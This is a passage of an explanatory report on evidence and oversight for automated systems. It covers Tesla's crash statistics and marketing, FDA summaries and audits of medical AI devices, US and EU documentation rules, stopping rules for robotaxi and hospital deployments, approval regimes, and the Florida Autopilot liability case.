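Tesla's statistics cover its supervised system, which its leaders have described as up to ten times safer than a human driver. Markey's office, drawing on a Reuters investigation, points out that Tesla counted its own crashes with airbag deployments but compared them with human crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which are more common. If airbags deployed in half of the crashes that led to towing, a system exactly as safe as a human would appear to have 50% fewer crashes. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features.

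Tesla counts a crash only if its driving system was on within five seconds of it. If a driver saw the car heading for trouble and took over six seconds before impact, the crash would not be in Tesla's figures. NHTSA's 30-second window would include that crash, though it also includes some that the driver caused alone. Publishing results for both windows would show how much the choice of window affects the figures.

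### Names and advertising

The name of a driver-assistance system can affect how closely people supervise it. In a 2019 IIHS survey, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", compared with a third or fewer for each of four other names. The survey covered only the names, and owners also see warnings in the car, so the results do not show how many crashes a name causes.

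California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla replied that it told drivers to stay attentive and that the department had known about the names for years. In 2024, Tesla added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". A judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing was deceptive and recommended suspending its state licences for 30 days. The department gave Tesla time to comply and dropped the suspension in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

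Since 2023, a separate California law has banned companies from naming or advertising partial automation in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car drives itself. In 2025, Chinese regulators went further and told carmakers not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance.

NHTSA has criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, but it considers marketing outside the scope of its crash-reporting order. It still uses the crash data to judge whether carmakers have designed their systems for foreseeable misuse. It can therefore act on drivers' misplaced trust as a safety defect, but usually only after crashes have revealed the problem.

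## What the public record shows about medical models

People outside a hospital rarely find out when a medical model misses a sick patient, so anyone who wants to know how well a model works depends heavily on documents. Hospitals, clinicians and patients don't all have access to the same documents.

| Record | Who can read it | What it can reveal | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device label | Hospitals and clinicians; patients, if the maker posts it online | Intended use, warnings and instructions | How the device performs in a particular hospital |
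| FDA clearance summary | Anyone | Why the FDA authorised the device, often with test results | Later versions and results in ordinary use |
| Model card, a short standard description of a model | Users of the hospital's record software | Inputs, training data and tests | Results the developer never collected |
| Published validation | Anyone, sometimes for a fee | Performance at named hospitals | Most products and most versions |
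| Adverse-event report | Anyone | A suspected injury or malfunction | Errors nobody noticed, and how often people use the device |
| Vendor documents under contract | The hospital's management | Test reports, known faults and notes on updates | Anything the contract doesn't require |

The FDA publishes clearance summaries only for software it has authorised as a medical device. The first Epic Sepsis Model came with hospitals' record software and had no FDA clearance, so hospitals had to rely on Epic's own documents until outside researchers tested it. Patients are in the worst position to learn about a model, because they often don't know that one played a part in their care.

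### One summary in detail

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Primary care staff take the photographs, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. No similar device existed, so IDx-DR went through the De Novo route for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA writes the public summary for a De Novo device, while the manufacturer writes the one for a 510(k) device.

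| Topic | In the FDA's summary of IDx-DR | Not in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinal damage; a trial of 900 people at ten primary care sites | Results from clinics outside the trial |
| Performance | Sensitivity of 87.4% and specificity of 89.5% | Whether screening with the software saved anyone's sight |
| Failure conditions | Warnings against use in patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, and a restriction to one model of camera | How often ordinary clinics ignore these limits, and how the software then performs |
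| Updates | A requirement for a protocol to judge which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The protocol itself, and the performance of later versions |

The percentages come from 819 patients, 198 of whom had more than mild disease. The software missed 25 of the 198 and wrongly referred 65 of the other 621, so 73% of its referrals were correct. If only 10% of a clinic's patients had more than mild disease, 48% of referrals would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. A clinic can do this calculation from the summary if it knows how common such disease is among its patients.

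Those percentages leave out a failure reported in the published trial. Human graders could read the photographs of 852 patients, but the software gave no result for 33 of them. The article's specificity figure of 90.7% is adjusted for the trial's deliberate recruitment of patients more likely to have the disease, so a reader who compared only the headline figures might think the software had improved.

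The FDA cleared a later version of IDx-DR in 2021, with its own summary. A clinic therefore needs to know which version it runs to tell which results apply.

### What most summaries leave out

Most clearance summaries omit basic details about the study behind the device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Only 368 described the type of study, 127 gave its location and 31 gave demographic characteristics of the participants. The median sample size was 300 among the summaries that reported one.

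A hospital with many elderly patients can't tell from most of these documents whether the developer tested the device on elderly people. The developer may have done so and left the results out of the summary, in which case the hospital has to ask for them.

According to RAPS (2025), a study by George Siontis and colleagues found that clinical performance studies were available for 505 of 903 AI medical devices (56%) when the FDA cleared them. A clinical performance study can be as simple as running the software on stored scans and comparing its answers with those of specialists. Such a comparison can show that the software finds tumours, but not that patients live longer when doctors use it.

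Hospitals could also learn from summaries how a device may change. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a public description of any predetermined change control plan, including its tests and how users will learn of an update. With that information, a hospital could decide in advance which updates it needs to test itself.

Few summaries can contain such a description because few devices have a plan. Eglovitch reports that Dabek and colleagues call this a "missed opportunity" to improve how devices perform. It also means that the public has no authorised plan to read for most devices. If a change is too small to need a new FDA application, a hospital would have to learn about it from the vendor.

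### The audit of 1,357 devices

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for clinical trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Their audit appeared in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026. It worked in three stages:

1. The team searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for each device's name together with outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.
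2. Software collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, and reviewers read the matching entries on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry.
3. The team searched PubMed again for articles that cited those registration numbers.

The team found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%). Twelve devices had results on the registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three trials (0.2% of all devices) had a main outcome that the team considered patient-centred, such as survival, serious illness, quality of life or ability to carry out daily activities. Another 28 measured accuracy or another indirect outcome, and three measured effects on workflow.

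The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data. But the paper's breakdown lists four as retrospective, which leaves 30 prospective trials.

Trials were especially rare in radiology, with three for 1,059 devices, compared with 12 for 126 cardiovascular devices. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. Nine trials enrolled fewer than 100 people, and only three reported results by race or ethnicity. Some of the paper's percentages rest on very small numbers. For example, its figure of 33% for radiology trials that excluded pregnant women represents one trial out of three.

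The audit almost certainly undercounts trials, because it could link a trial to a device only if the FDA's page gave the registration number. MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden, tested breast-screening software that the FDA has cleared. The audit lists no trial conducted entirely in one country outside the United States, so MASAI is evidently not among the 34, even though the paper cites it. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed trials, including unregistered studies and tests that manufacturers never made public.

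A hospital would rarely find public evidence that an AI device improves patients' health, even if the true number of devices with such evidence were several times higher. High accuracy is no substitute for this evidence, because a correct alert adds little if doctors have already started treatment, as they often had at Michigan.

The audit doesn't show that the other 1,354 devices are unsafe. It did not measure harm or compare them with devices without AI, many of which also reach the market through the 510(k) route with little clinical evidence. Survival is also a poor test for some AI devices. Software that measures the volume of a heart chamber needs to be accurate, and a trial would need a huge number of patients to detect any effect on deaths.

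The paper proposes a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and trials of at least 2,000 afterwards. It defends the first number by pointing out that most existing trials are smaller, which shows that the rule would change something but not that 500 is the right number. The second is too low for many purposes. Suppose a hospital's death rate is 10% and a model might reduce it to 8%. The number of patients needed in each half of a trial, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

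n = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

The trial would need about 6,400 patients in total. With 2,000, it could reliably detect only a fall to about 6.5% or lower, which would be a remarkably large effect for software. Comparing the effect between men and women, or between ethnic groups, would take many more patients.

### Why adverse-event reports miss wrong predictions

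A manufacturer must tell the FDA when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must also report such deaths and serious injuries. Doctors' offices don't have to, although IDx-DR was designed for primary care.

These rules suit obvious failures, such as a pump that stops or a battery that catches fire, but a wrong prediction is harder to recognise. If software rates a scan as normal and the patient develops cancer two years later, someone has to find the old scan, realise that the tumour was already visible and link the delayed diagnosis to the software.

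Some errors are also expected. IDx-DR missed disease in 25 of the 819 people in its trial, so it would miss about 3,000 cases if clinics used it on 100,000 similar patients. The device would be working as its summary describes, and a clinic might see no malfunction to report. If its sensitivity fell from 87% to 80%, a clinic that screened 1,000 such patients would miss about 48 cases instead of 30. The extra 18 would look like the rest, so only someone who counted the missed cases would notice the decline.

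In 2023, David Lyell and colleagues at Macquarie University published an analysis of 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, were the main contributor in 82% of them. Only 7% concerned how people had used the device, but those were about four times as likely to involve harm.

An analysis of reports can't count errors that nobody reported. Under-reporting is a more likely explanation for much of the pattern than these devices nearly always predicting correctly when they had good data, because IDx-DR missed cases in patients whose photographs it had accepted.

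The study of 691 devices found 489 adverse events, all involving just 36 of the devices. The other 655 had no reports. Some of those may be very safe, while others may have few users or users who never check the output. A hospital can't tell which explanation applies without knowing how often clinicians use each device, just as people outside a robotaxi company can't calculate a crash rate without mileage.

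### Model cards in hospital record software

Since January 2025, a US rule has required some developers to give hospitals much of the information that clearance summaries lack. The rule comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic record software. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that 99% of hospitals had certified software in 2024, so the rule affected almost all of them.

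The rule requires a company that supplies a predictive model with its certified software to let users see 31 facts about the model. These include what the model predicts, which patients it is for, which uses to avoid, what its inputs are, who was in the training data, how it performed on outside data and how often the developer will update it. The company must also assess the model's risks and review the information regularly. If the hospital gets a model from somebody else, the software only has to provide a place to record the same facts.

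This information would have been useful to hospitals that bought the first Epic Sepsis Model. A buyer who knew that Epic had defined sepsis from billing codes, and that antibiotics were among the inputs, would have had reason to doubt how early the model's warnings would come. However, the rule doesn't require developers to carry out an outside validation, and those without one can state that the information is unavailable.

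ONC proposed removing these requirements in December 2025 and published the final rule that removes them, known as HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* sets out the deleted paragraphs, which cover both the facts about each model and the management of its risks. Developers must comply until the removal takes effect on 28 December 2026. ONC abandoned more than half of the 34 removals it had proposed for other parts of its certification programme, but it went ahead with this one.

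ONC based this on developers' reports that most clinicians did not engage with the information. That is believable, since a nurse with an alert to answer has no time to read about training data. But low use by clinicians is a poor measure of a model card's value, because the people who most need it are those who choose the model, set its threshold and test it, and a hospital may have only a few of them.

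The American Hospital Association objected to the change and asked ONC to keep the existing requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports complaints from hospitals and clinicians that the burden of vetting AI would shift to them. ONC has said it may address AI oversight again in a later rule, which it could propose before the end of 2026.

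Developers can still publish model cards voluntarily, and hospitals can demand them in contracts. Legal 500 advises hospitals to review their agreements for this reason. Commenters warned ONC that developers might drop features it no longer requires and then sell them as paid extras. ONC replied that customers probably pay for these features already and would now be able to see the price. A large hospital group can insist on a full test report before it signs, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power and fewer patients for its own tests of the model.

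### The EU's duties for medical AI

The European Union's AI Act would require more documentation than the American rules, though most of it would not be public. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical AI tool counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an independent body to assess it. The Act places duties on both the developer and the hospital for high-risk tools.

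| Duty | Who must carry it out | What it covers | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Developer | Design, data, testing, risk management and planned changes | The assessment body and regulators |
| Instructions for use | Developer | Purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, required inputs, human oversight and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | The hospital |
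| Monitoring after sale | Developer | Collecting and analysing performance data for as long as the system is in use | Regulators, who can inspect the plan |
| Use and oversight | Hospital | Following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, keeping its logs for at least six months and reporting risks | The developer and regulators, if the hospital finds a risk |

The instructions would give a hospital much of what an American model card contains. The monitoring duty could catch errors that adverse-event reports miss, because the developer would have to look for problems instead of waiting for complaints. The monitoring would still depend on hospitals sharing patients' outcomes.

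The Act adds little to the reporting of individual injuries. For medical devices, its own incident reports cover only breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. Injuries are still reported under the existing device rules, which also have difficulty capturing harm from predictions that nobody recognises as wrong.

These high-risk duties don't apply to medical devices yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but an amending law published in July 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The EU delayed the Act's high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards developers need to show compliance weren't ready. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also lets the European Commission limit duties where device law already gives equal protection.

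Older products may be exempt for longer. If a developer lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Developers therefore don't have to reassess every existing product at once, but they also have a reason to keep selling an old design instead of a better one that would have to meet all the new requirements.

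The duties may never apply directly. The Commission's December 2025 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* would move medical devices to a different part of the Act. Device law would then govern them, and the Commission could bring back some of the AI requirements through later rules. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* objects that patients would lose direct guarantees on risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, with no certainty about what would replace them. The association represents product-testing companies, so it has an interest in keeping the requirements, but it is right that the replacement rules don't exist yet.

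On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants the Commission to write rules specifically for AI devices, and hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The committee's position is not law, and the AI Act's duties will start in August 2028 unless the Parliament and the EU's member governments agree on a change before then.

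## Deciding when to deploy, restrict or withdraw a system

Companies and hospitals have to decide whether to use a system before anyone knows all the ways it can fail. They can start where mistakes do little harm, expand use as evidence comes in, and decide in advance what would make them stop. This approach is easier to defend than relying on a single judgment that the system is safe.

### Silent trials and small releases

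A silent trial, in which staff don't see the model's scores, shows a hospital how many alerts the model would raise and how many would be correct. It doesn't show whether nurses would act on the alerts, or whether doctors would become less careful with patients who never trigger one. Even if the results are excellent, the hospital should therefore move to a small live release rather than use the model everywhere.

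Where a hospital first deploys a sepsis model affects what it can learn. These models tend to perform best in emergency departments, so a hospital that starts there takes less risk but learns little about how the model will perform on its wards. If it starts on a ward with extra nurses, the release may succeed because of the added staffing.

For a robotaxi company, a small release limits some of the harm from an unknown fault but not all of it. The expected number of injuries is roughly:

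injuries = k + r × m × t

- k is the number of injuries before anyone recognises the pattern.
- r is the number of injuries the fault causes per mile.
- m is the number of miles the cars drive each week.
- t is the number of weeks between recognising the pattern and stopping the cars.

Suppose a fault injures someone every two million miles, and the company recognises it after two injuries, then takes three weeks to act. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week, so there would be six more injuries in those three weeks, for a total of eight. With only 100 cars, driving about 105,000 miles a week, the expected number of further injuries would be about 0.16. The small release nearly eliminates injuries during the company's response, but the first two would still happen, over about nine months instead of a week. To prevent those, the company has to look for warning signs that come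 before injuries, such as cars entering closed lanes.

Test mileage is a poor substitute for a cautious launch. The California DMV requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before an ordinary-sized car can enter commercial service. This requirement can screen out little more than cars that fail constantly. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash is consistent with a rate as high as 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers.

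A limit on fleet size also caps the total number of crashes, which a target crash rate can't do. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times, even though its crash rate per mile was falling.

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule specifies in advance which results will halt or shrink a deployment. Clinical trials have long used such rules, partly because people who believe in a treatment can find a reason to discount each bad result. The rule has to specify what qualifies as a failure, who counts the failures and what happens when the count reaches the limit.

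Suppose a robotaxi company returns to freeways after fixing how its cars handle closed lanes. Cars tend to fail together at the same closure, so the company counts closures rather than cars. It would accept mishandling one closure in 1,000 but not one in 100, and it reviews the first 300 closures its cars encounter.

| The company leaves freeways after | Chance of stopping if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of stopping if the true rate is 1 in 100 |
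|---|---|---|
| One mishandled closure | 26% | 95% |
| Two | 4% | 80% |
| Three | 0.4% | 58% |

For the second row, the chance of at most one failure at the higher rate is 0.99³⁰⁰ + 300 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 20%, so the company stops about 80% of the time.

The rule in the first row is best when a mistake could kill a road worker. It has a one-in-four chance of stopping a good system, but that would mean some lost business and slower rides until engineers have looked at the incident. After several clean sets of 300 closures, the company could reasonably move to the second row. Under the strictest rule, Waymo would have left freeways at the first of the closed-lane incidents reported from 1 October 2026, about six weeks before California ordered it off them.

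A hospital needs a different rule because switching off a model can harm patients. Suppose a hospital has about 20 sepsis cases a month. Its silent trial suggested that the model catches 80% of them, and the hospital would consider 60% unacceptable. Under its rule, if the model misses eight or more of 20 cases in a month, nurses go back to checking every patient by hand that day, and a review group decides within a week whether to turn off the alerts.

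If the model still catches 80% of cases, it has about a 3% chance of reaching the limit of eight misses in a month. If it catches only 60%, the chance is 58% in one month and 93% at least once in three months. But even a model that still catches 80% has about a 32% chance of reaching the limit at least once in a year (1 − 0.968¹²), so the hospital shouldn't withdraw it automatically. A model that catches 60% of cases may still help if nurses no longer rely on it alone.

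This rule depends on somebody looking for sepsis among patients who had no alert. If reviewers examine only the patients the model flagged, they will find no missed cases, and the hospital will never reach its limit.

### A person who can stop it and a fallback that works

A stopping rule needs a named person who can reach the off switch and use it without a sales manager's agreement. Manheim and Homewood warn that some automated systems include a human only as a formality and aren't designed to let that person's judgement change anything. Health Data Management suggests using drills and incident reviews to test whether a hospital's protocol for suspending a device works. A good drill would take place on a Sunday night, when the person with authority may be asleep and the vendor's helpdesk closed.

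Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* gives the everyday example of an automated lorry that returns to its depot with mud over a forward-facing sensor and is due to leave again at 5 a.m. Someone has to know whether cleaning is enough or the sensor needs recalibrating, and someone must have the authority to keep the lorry at the depot.

The fallback also has to exist before anyone needs it. A hospital that has stopped routine manual checks for sepsis can't safely turn off its model until it has enough trained staff to restart those checks. Passengers can usually take a taxi instead of a robotaxi, but if Tesla had to suspend the Cybercab's software, a private owner couldn't use their $29,990 car. A system with no fallback becomes harder for a developer or regulator to withdraw as more people depend on it.

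### Who decides

The table compares five systems of approval. Some give a regulator most of its power before launch, and others mainly afterwards.

| System | Who decides on first use | Status in early December 2026 | Power over a system already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal vehicle law | The carmaker, which certifies its own vehicle | In force; NHTSA is rewriting standards that assume a human driver | NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, which the carmaker can contest in court |
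| California permits | The Department of Motor Vehicles, plus the utilities commission for robotaxi services | Stricter rules adopted in April 2026 and taking effect in stages | The department can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The government | Law since 2024; full implementation planned for 2027 | The government will be able to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation |
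| United Nations regulations | A national approval authority | Lane-keeping rules in force since 2021; wider rules not in force before 2027 | The authority that gave the approval can withdraw it |
| US medical-device law | The FDA, usually through 510(k) clearance | In force; the FDA is considering changes for generative AI | The FDA can order a recall when serious harm or death is reasonably likely, but companies start most recalls themselves |

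#### Self-certification and the Cybercab

Most countries require approval before a new type of vehicle goes on the road, but US carmakers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards and NHTSA checks afterwards (The Standard, 2026). Tesla began charging for Cybercab rides in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

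Tesla's Cybercab lacks the foot brake control that one federal standard requires. On 10 September, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. The agency asked whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary controls fitted. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that some standards don't apply to a car with no human driver. Tesla requested eight extra weeks and got about four, according to Rivers, and it filed its confidential answer on 30 October.

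The audit hasn't stopped Tesla from expanding. Teslarati's *Welcome to Vice City* (2026) reports that Cybercab rides started in Dallas on 19 November and that Tesla has announced a Miami launch for 10 December. In early November, UA.News reported that NHTSA had not said the car failed any standard. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thinks the car fails the standards under any reasonable reading. In International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi Hours After Austin Launch*, Koopman predicted that regulators could take years to resolve the question while the cars kept running. A similar review of Zoox lasted from 2022 to 2025, according to ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026).

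Zoox now has an exemption from some standards, which limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla says the Cybercab already complies and needs no exemption, which would let it build cars without that limit, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Neither route tests how well the software drives, so a company could satisfy regulators about missing pedals without showing that its cars recognise a school bus. NHTSA's exemption decisions cover matters such as stopping distance, not the overall safety of the self-driving technology, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026).

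The legal question may also change before the audit ends, because NHTSA has begun work on eight sets of rule changes covering brake pedals, mirrors and other equipment. It says the existing standards remain in force in the meantime.

#### California's permits

Before launching in California, a company must satisfy the Department of Motor Vehicles that its system poses no "unreasonable risk", using a safety case that covers at least 14 areas. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules don't define that phrase. Without a definition, companies have little idea how safe their systems must be, but the department can act on a pattern of near misses before anyone is hurt, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. Companies also need a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including new days of operation.

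A robotaxi company needs a second permit, from the state's utilities commission, to carry passengers. On 3 December 2026 the commission decided that if it suspended a permit only because the department had acted against the company, the department's decision to reinstate the company can be enough to restore the permit. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) describes an exception for separate concerns about passenger safety.

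California's power may not last in its present form. Covington reports that a truckers' union plans to sue over the new rules, that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them, and that some of the design requirements may conflict with federal law. The power also applies only within the state, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways elsewhere by its own choice.

#### Britain and the United Nations

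The UK's Act makes one organisation, the authorised self-driving entity, legally responsible for the driving system and its continued compliance. Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* explains that later regulations and guidance will supply much of the detail. A draft statement of safety principles sets the standard as that of a careful and competent human driver. Parliament still has to approve the final version, and the government expects to consult on the rest of the framework around the end of 2026, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

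The government will use the principles to authorise vehicles and to assess the fleet each year. TechUK, which represents technology companies, welcomes the decision to describe good driving behaviour instead of setting numerical targets. This makes the principles easier to apply to unusual situations, but without a number a regulator will find it harder to decide when a run of bad results justifies suspension, so each authorisation would need stopping rules. Local authorities also have a say, and the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services, including road danger, congestion and contact with emergency services.

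National authorities approve vehicles under regulations written by the United Nations, and countries that apply a regulation accept each other's approvals. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and later amendments raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. A draft regulation covering automated driving in general was due for a vote in June 2026 and could take effect in January 2027 at the earliest. It would require a safety case, an audit of how the developer manages safety, and reports on vehicles in use.

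Mutual acceptance of approvals saves companies from repeating tests in every country, but the country where a fault appears may not be the one that can withdraw the approval. In that case, it has to notify the country that approved the car and ask it to act. The United States doesn't take part in this system.

#### Medical devices

A 510(k) clearance shows only that a device is comparable to an existing one, so the hospital still has to decide whether to use it, on which patients and at what threshold. A hospital can switch off its own copy immediately, but it has no power over the same model elsewhere. The FDA can act nationally, but only on products that count as devices. Software such as the first Epic Sepsis Model had no clearance to withdraw, so the decision to stop using it lay with Epic and each hospital. California can bar a company's self-driving cars from freeways while letting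 them continue on other roads, and no medical regulator has a routine equivalent of that power.

### Whether safer than average is enough

Waymo believes a system safer than human drivers should keep running while engineers repair its known faults, so it refused to suspend service around Austin's schools. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known version of this argument in 2017. They modelled the effects of introducing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Starting early saved more lives in most of their scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. Jonathan Slotkin, an American neurosurgeon, made the case in medical terms in *The New York Times* in December 2025, arguing that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment plainly works because it would be wrong to keep withholding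 it.

Waymo's own figures allow a rough estimate of how many injury crashes a complete withdrawal would add. Its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for its human benchmark. If people drove all four million of its weekly miles instead, there would be about 12 more injury crashes each week. The real number would be lower, because robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. If only 60% of the miles needed replacing, human drivers would have about nine injury crashes a week, compared with the robotaxis' 2.7, an increase of about six. Even that increase is a serious objection to withdrawing the whole fleet because of a fault that has injured nobody.

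The objection that restricting a system can lead to more deaths is much weaker against a narrow restriction. A freeway ban leaves Waymo's city driving in place, along with the safety benefit that researchers have measured there. Waymo's published comparison doesn't cover freeways, so the company can't use it to show that a freeway ban increases deaths. The ban could still do some harm, because some passengers will drive themselves and others will take longer trips on surface streets, which are more dangerous per mile for human drivers. Waymo could help settle the matter by publishing its freeway crash rate.

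Opponents of the average-safety view give several reasons for tighter limits, and one is repeated failure. CBS News reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles relied on this reason when it imposed the freeway ban. Waymo had already tried twice to fix how its cars handled freeway construction, in April and in June, and cars entered closed lanes after both repairs. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of success from few attempts, adds one success and one failure to the record. With no successes in two attempts, it puts the chance that the next repair works at (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 25%. The true chance may well be higher because engineers learn from failed repairs, but the company's confidence in a third repair shouldn't be enough to restore full service.

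Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that a good average isn't sufficient if a system moves risk onto vulnerable people or drives in ways that would count as negligent in a human. Unlike passengers, road workers and children getting off a bus don't choose to be near a robotaxi. If a system cut injuries in a city from 100 a year to 30, but injuries to road workers rose from one to three, the total would fall by 70% while the workers' risk tripled. The UK's draft principles would address this. Under them, Clinch and Chamberlayne report in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, developers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

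Lack of consent isn't always a reason to withdraw the cars, though. Pedestrians never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, and Waymo's cars have injured far fewer of them than its benchmark predicted. Withdrawing the cars would expose some pedestrians to that greater risk again without their consent. The objection is therefore strongest when the risk to a particular group has risen, and the fitting remedy is to keep the cars away from that group until the developer can show that its risk is not higher.

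Rare harms that nobody measures are harder to weigh, especially in medicine. Innolitics would rely more on monitoring after a product goes on sale, while Abulibdeh and colleagues want trials of patient outcomes. In the New Jersey study of Epic's Deterioration Index, mortality among high-risk patients fell by 4.5 percentage points. Switching the index off would lead to four or five more deaths for every 100 such patients if it caused the whole fall, but none if other improvements in care did. In the second case, switching it off might also spare patients from errors that the hospitals had never counted.

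A hospital in that position can introduce the model ward by ward in random order and compare deaths and missed cases in wards with and without it, instead of withdrawing the model or trusting it. Slotkin's analogy supports this more than it supports unlimited deployment, because doctors who end a trial early follow a rule written beforehand, with a comparison group and someone counting the harms.

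### Liability and control

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and it also faced $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

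The division of blame roughly follows control. McGee had the wheel and the brake, and Tesla says his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Tesla decided on which roads Autopilot would switch on and how soon it would warn a driver who looked away. Tesla's 33% share of the compensatory damages is $43 million, which implies a total of about $130 million. With punitive damages included, Tesla would pay roughly three-quarters of the $330 million total. That exceeds its share of the blame because punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, not to divide the loss.

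Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, which has not yet ruled. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counted only Tesla's $43 million in compensation, the limit would cut the total from $243 million to about $172 million. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

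The central dispute is over what caused the crash. Benavides's estate and Angulo say that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla told the court that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, was the cause (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Recklessness and defects could both have contributed. Driver monitoring exists to deal with distracted drivers, so a driver's recklessness doesn't by itself show that the monitoring was adequate.

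Whatever the court decides, the jury's verdict came too late to correct the software involved. It came more than six years after the crash and about 20 months after the recall that strengthened Autopilot's warnings. Lawsuits can push a developer to take more care with its next system, but they are too slow to stop a fault in cars already on the road.

The UK's Act matches responsibility to control more directly. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, the person in the car is not responsible for how it drives. Fleet operators are still responsible for what they control, so if the lorry with the muddy sensor crashed, investigators would also ask why the operator had let it leave the depot.

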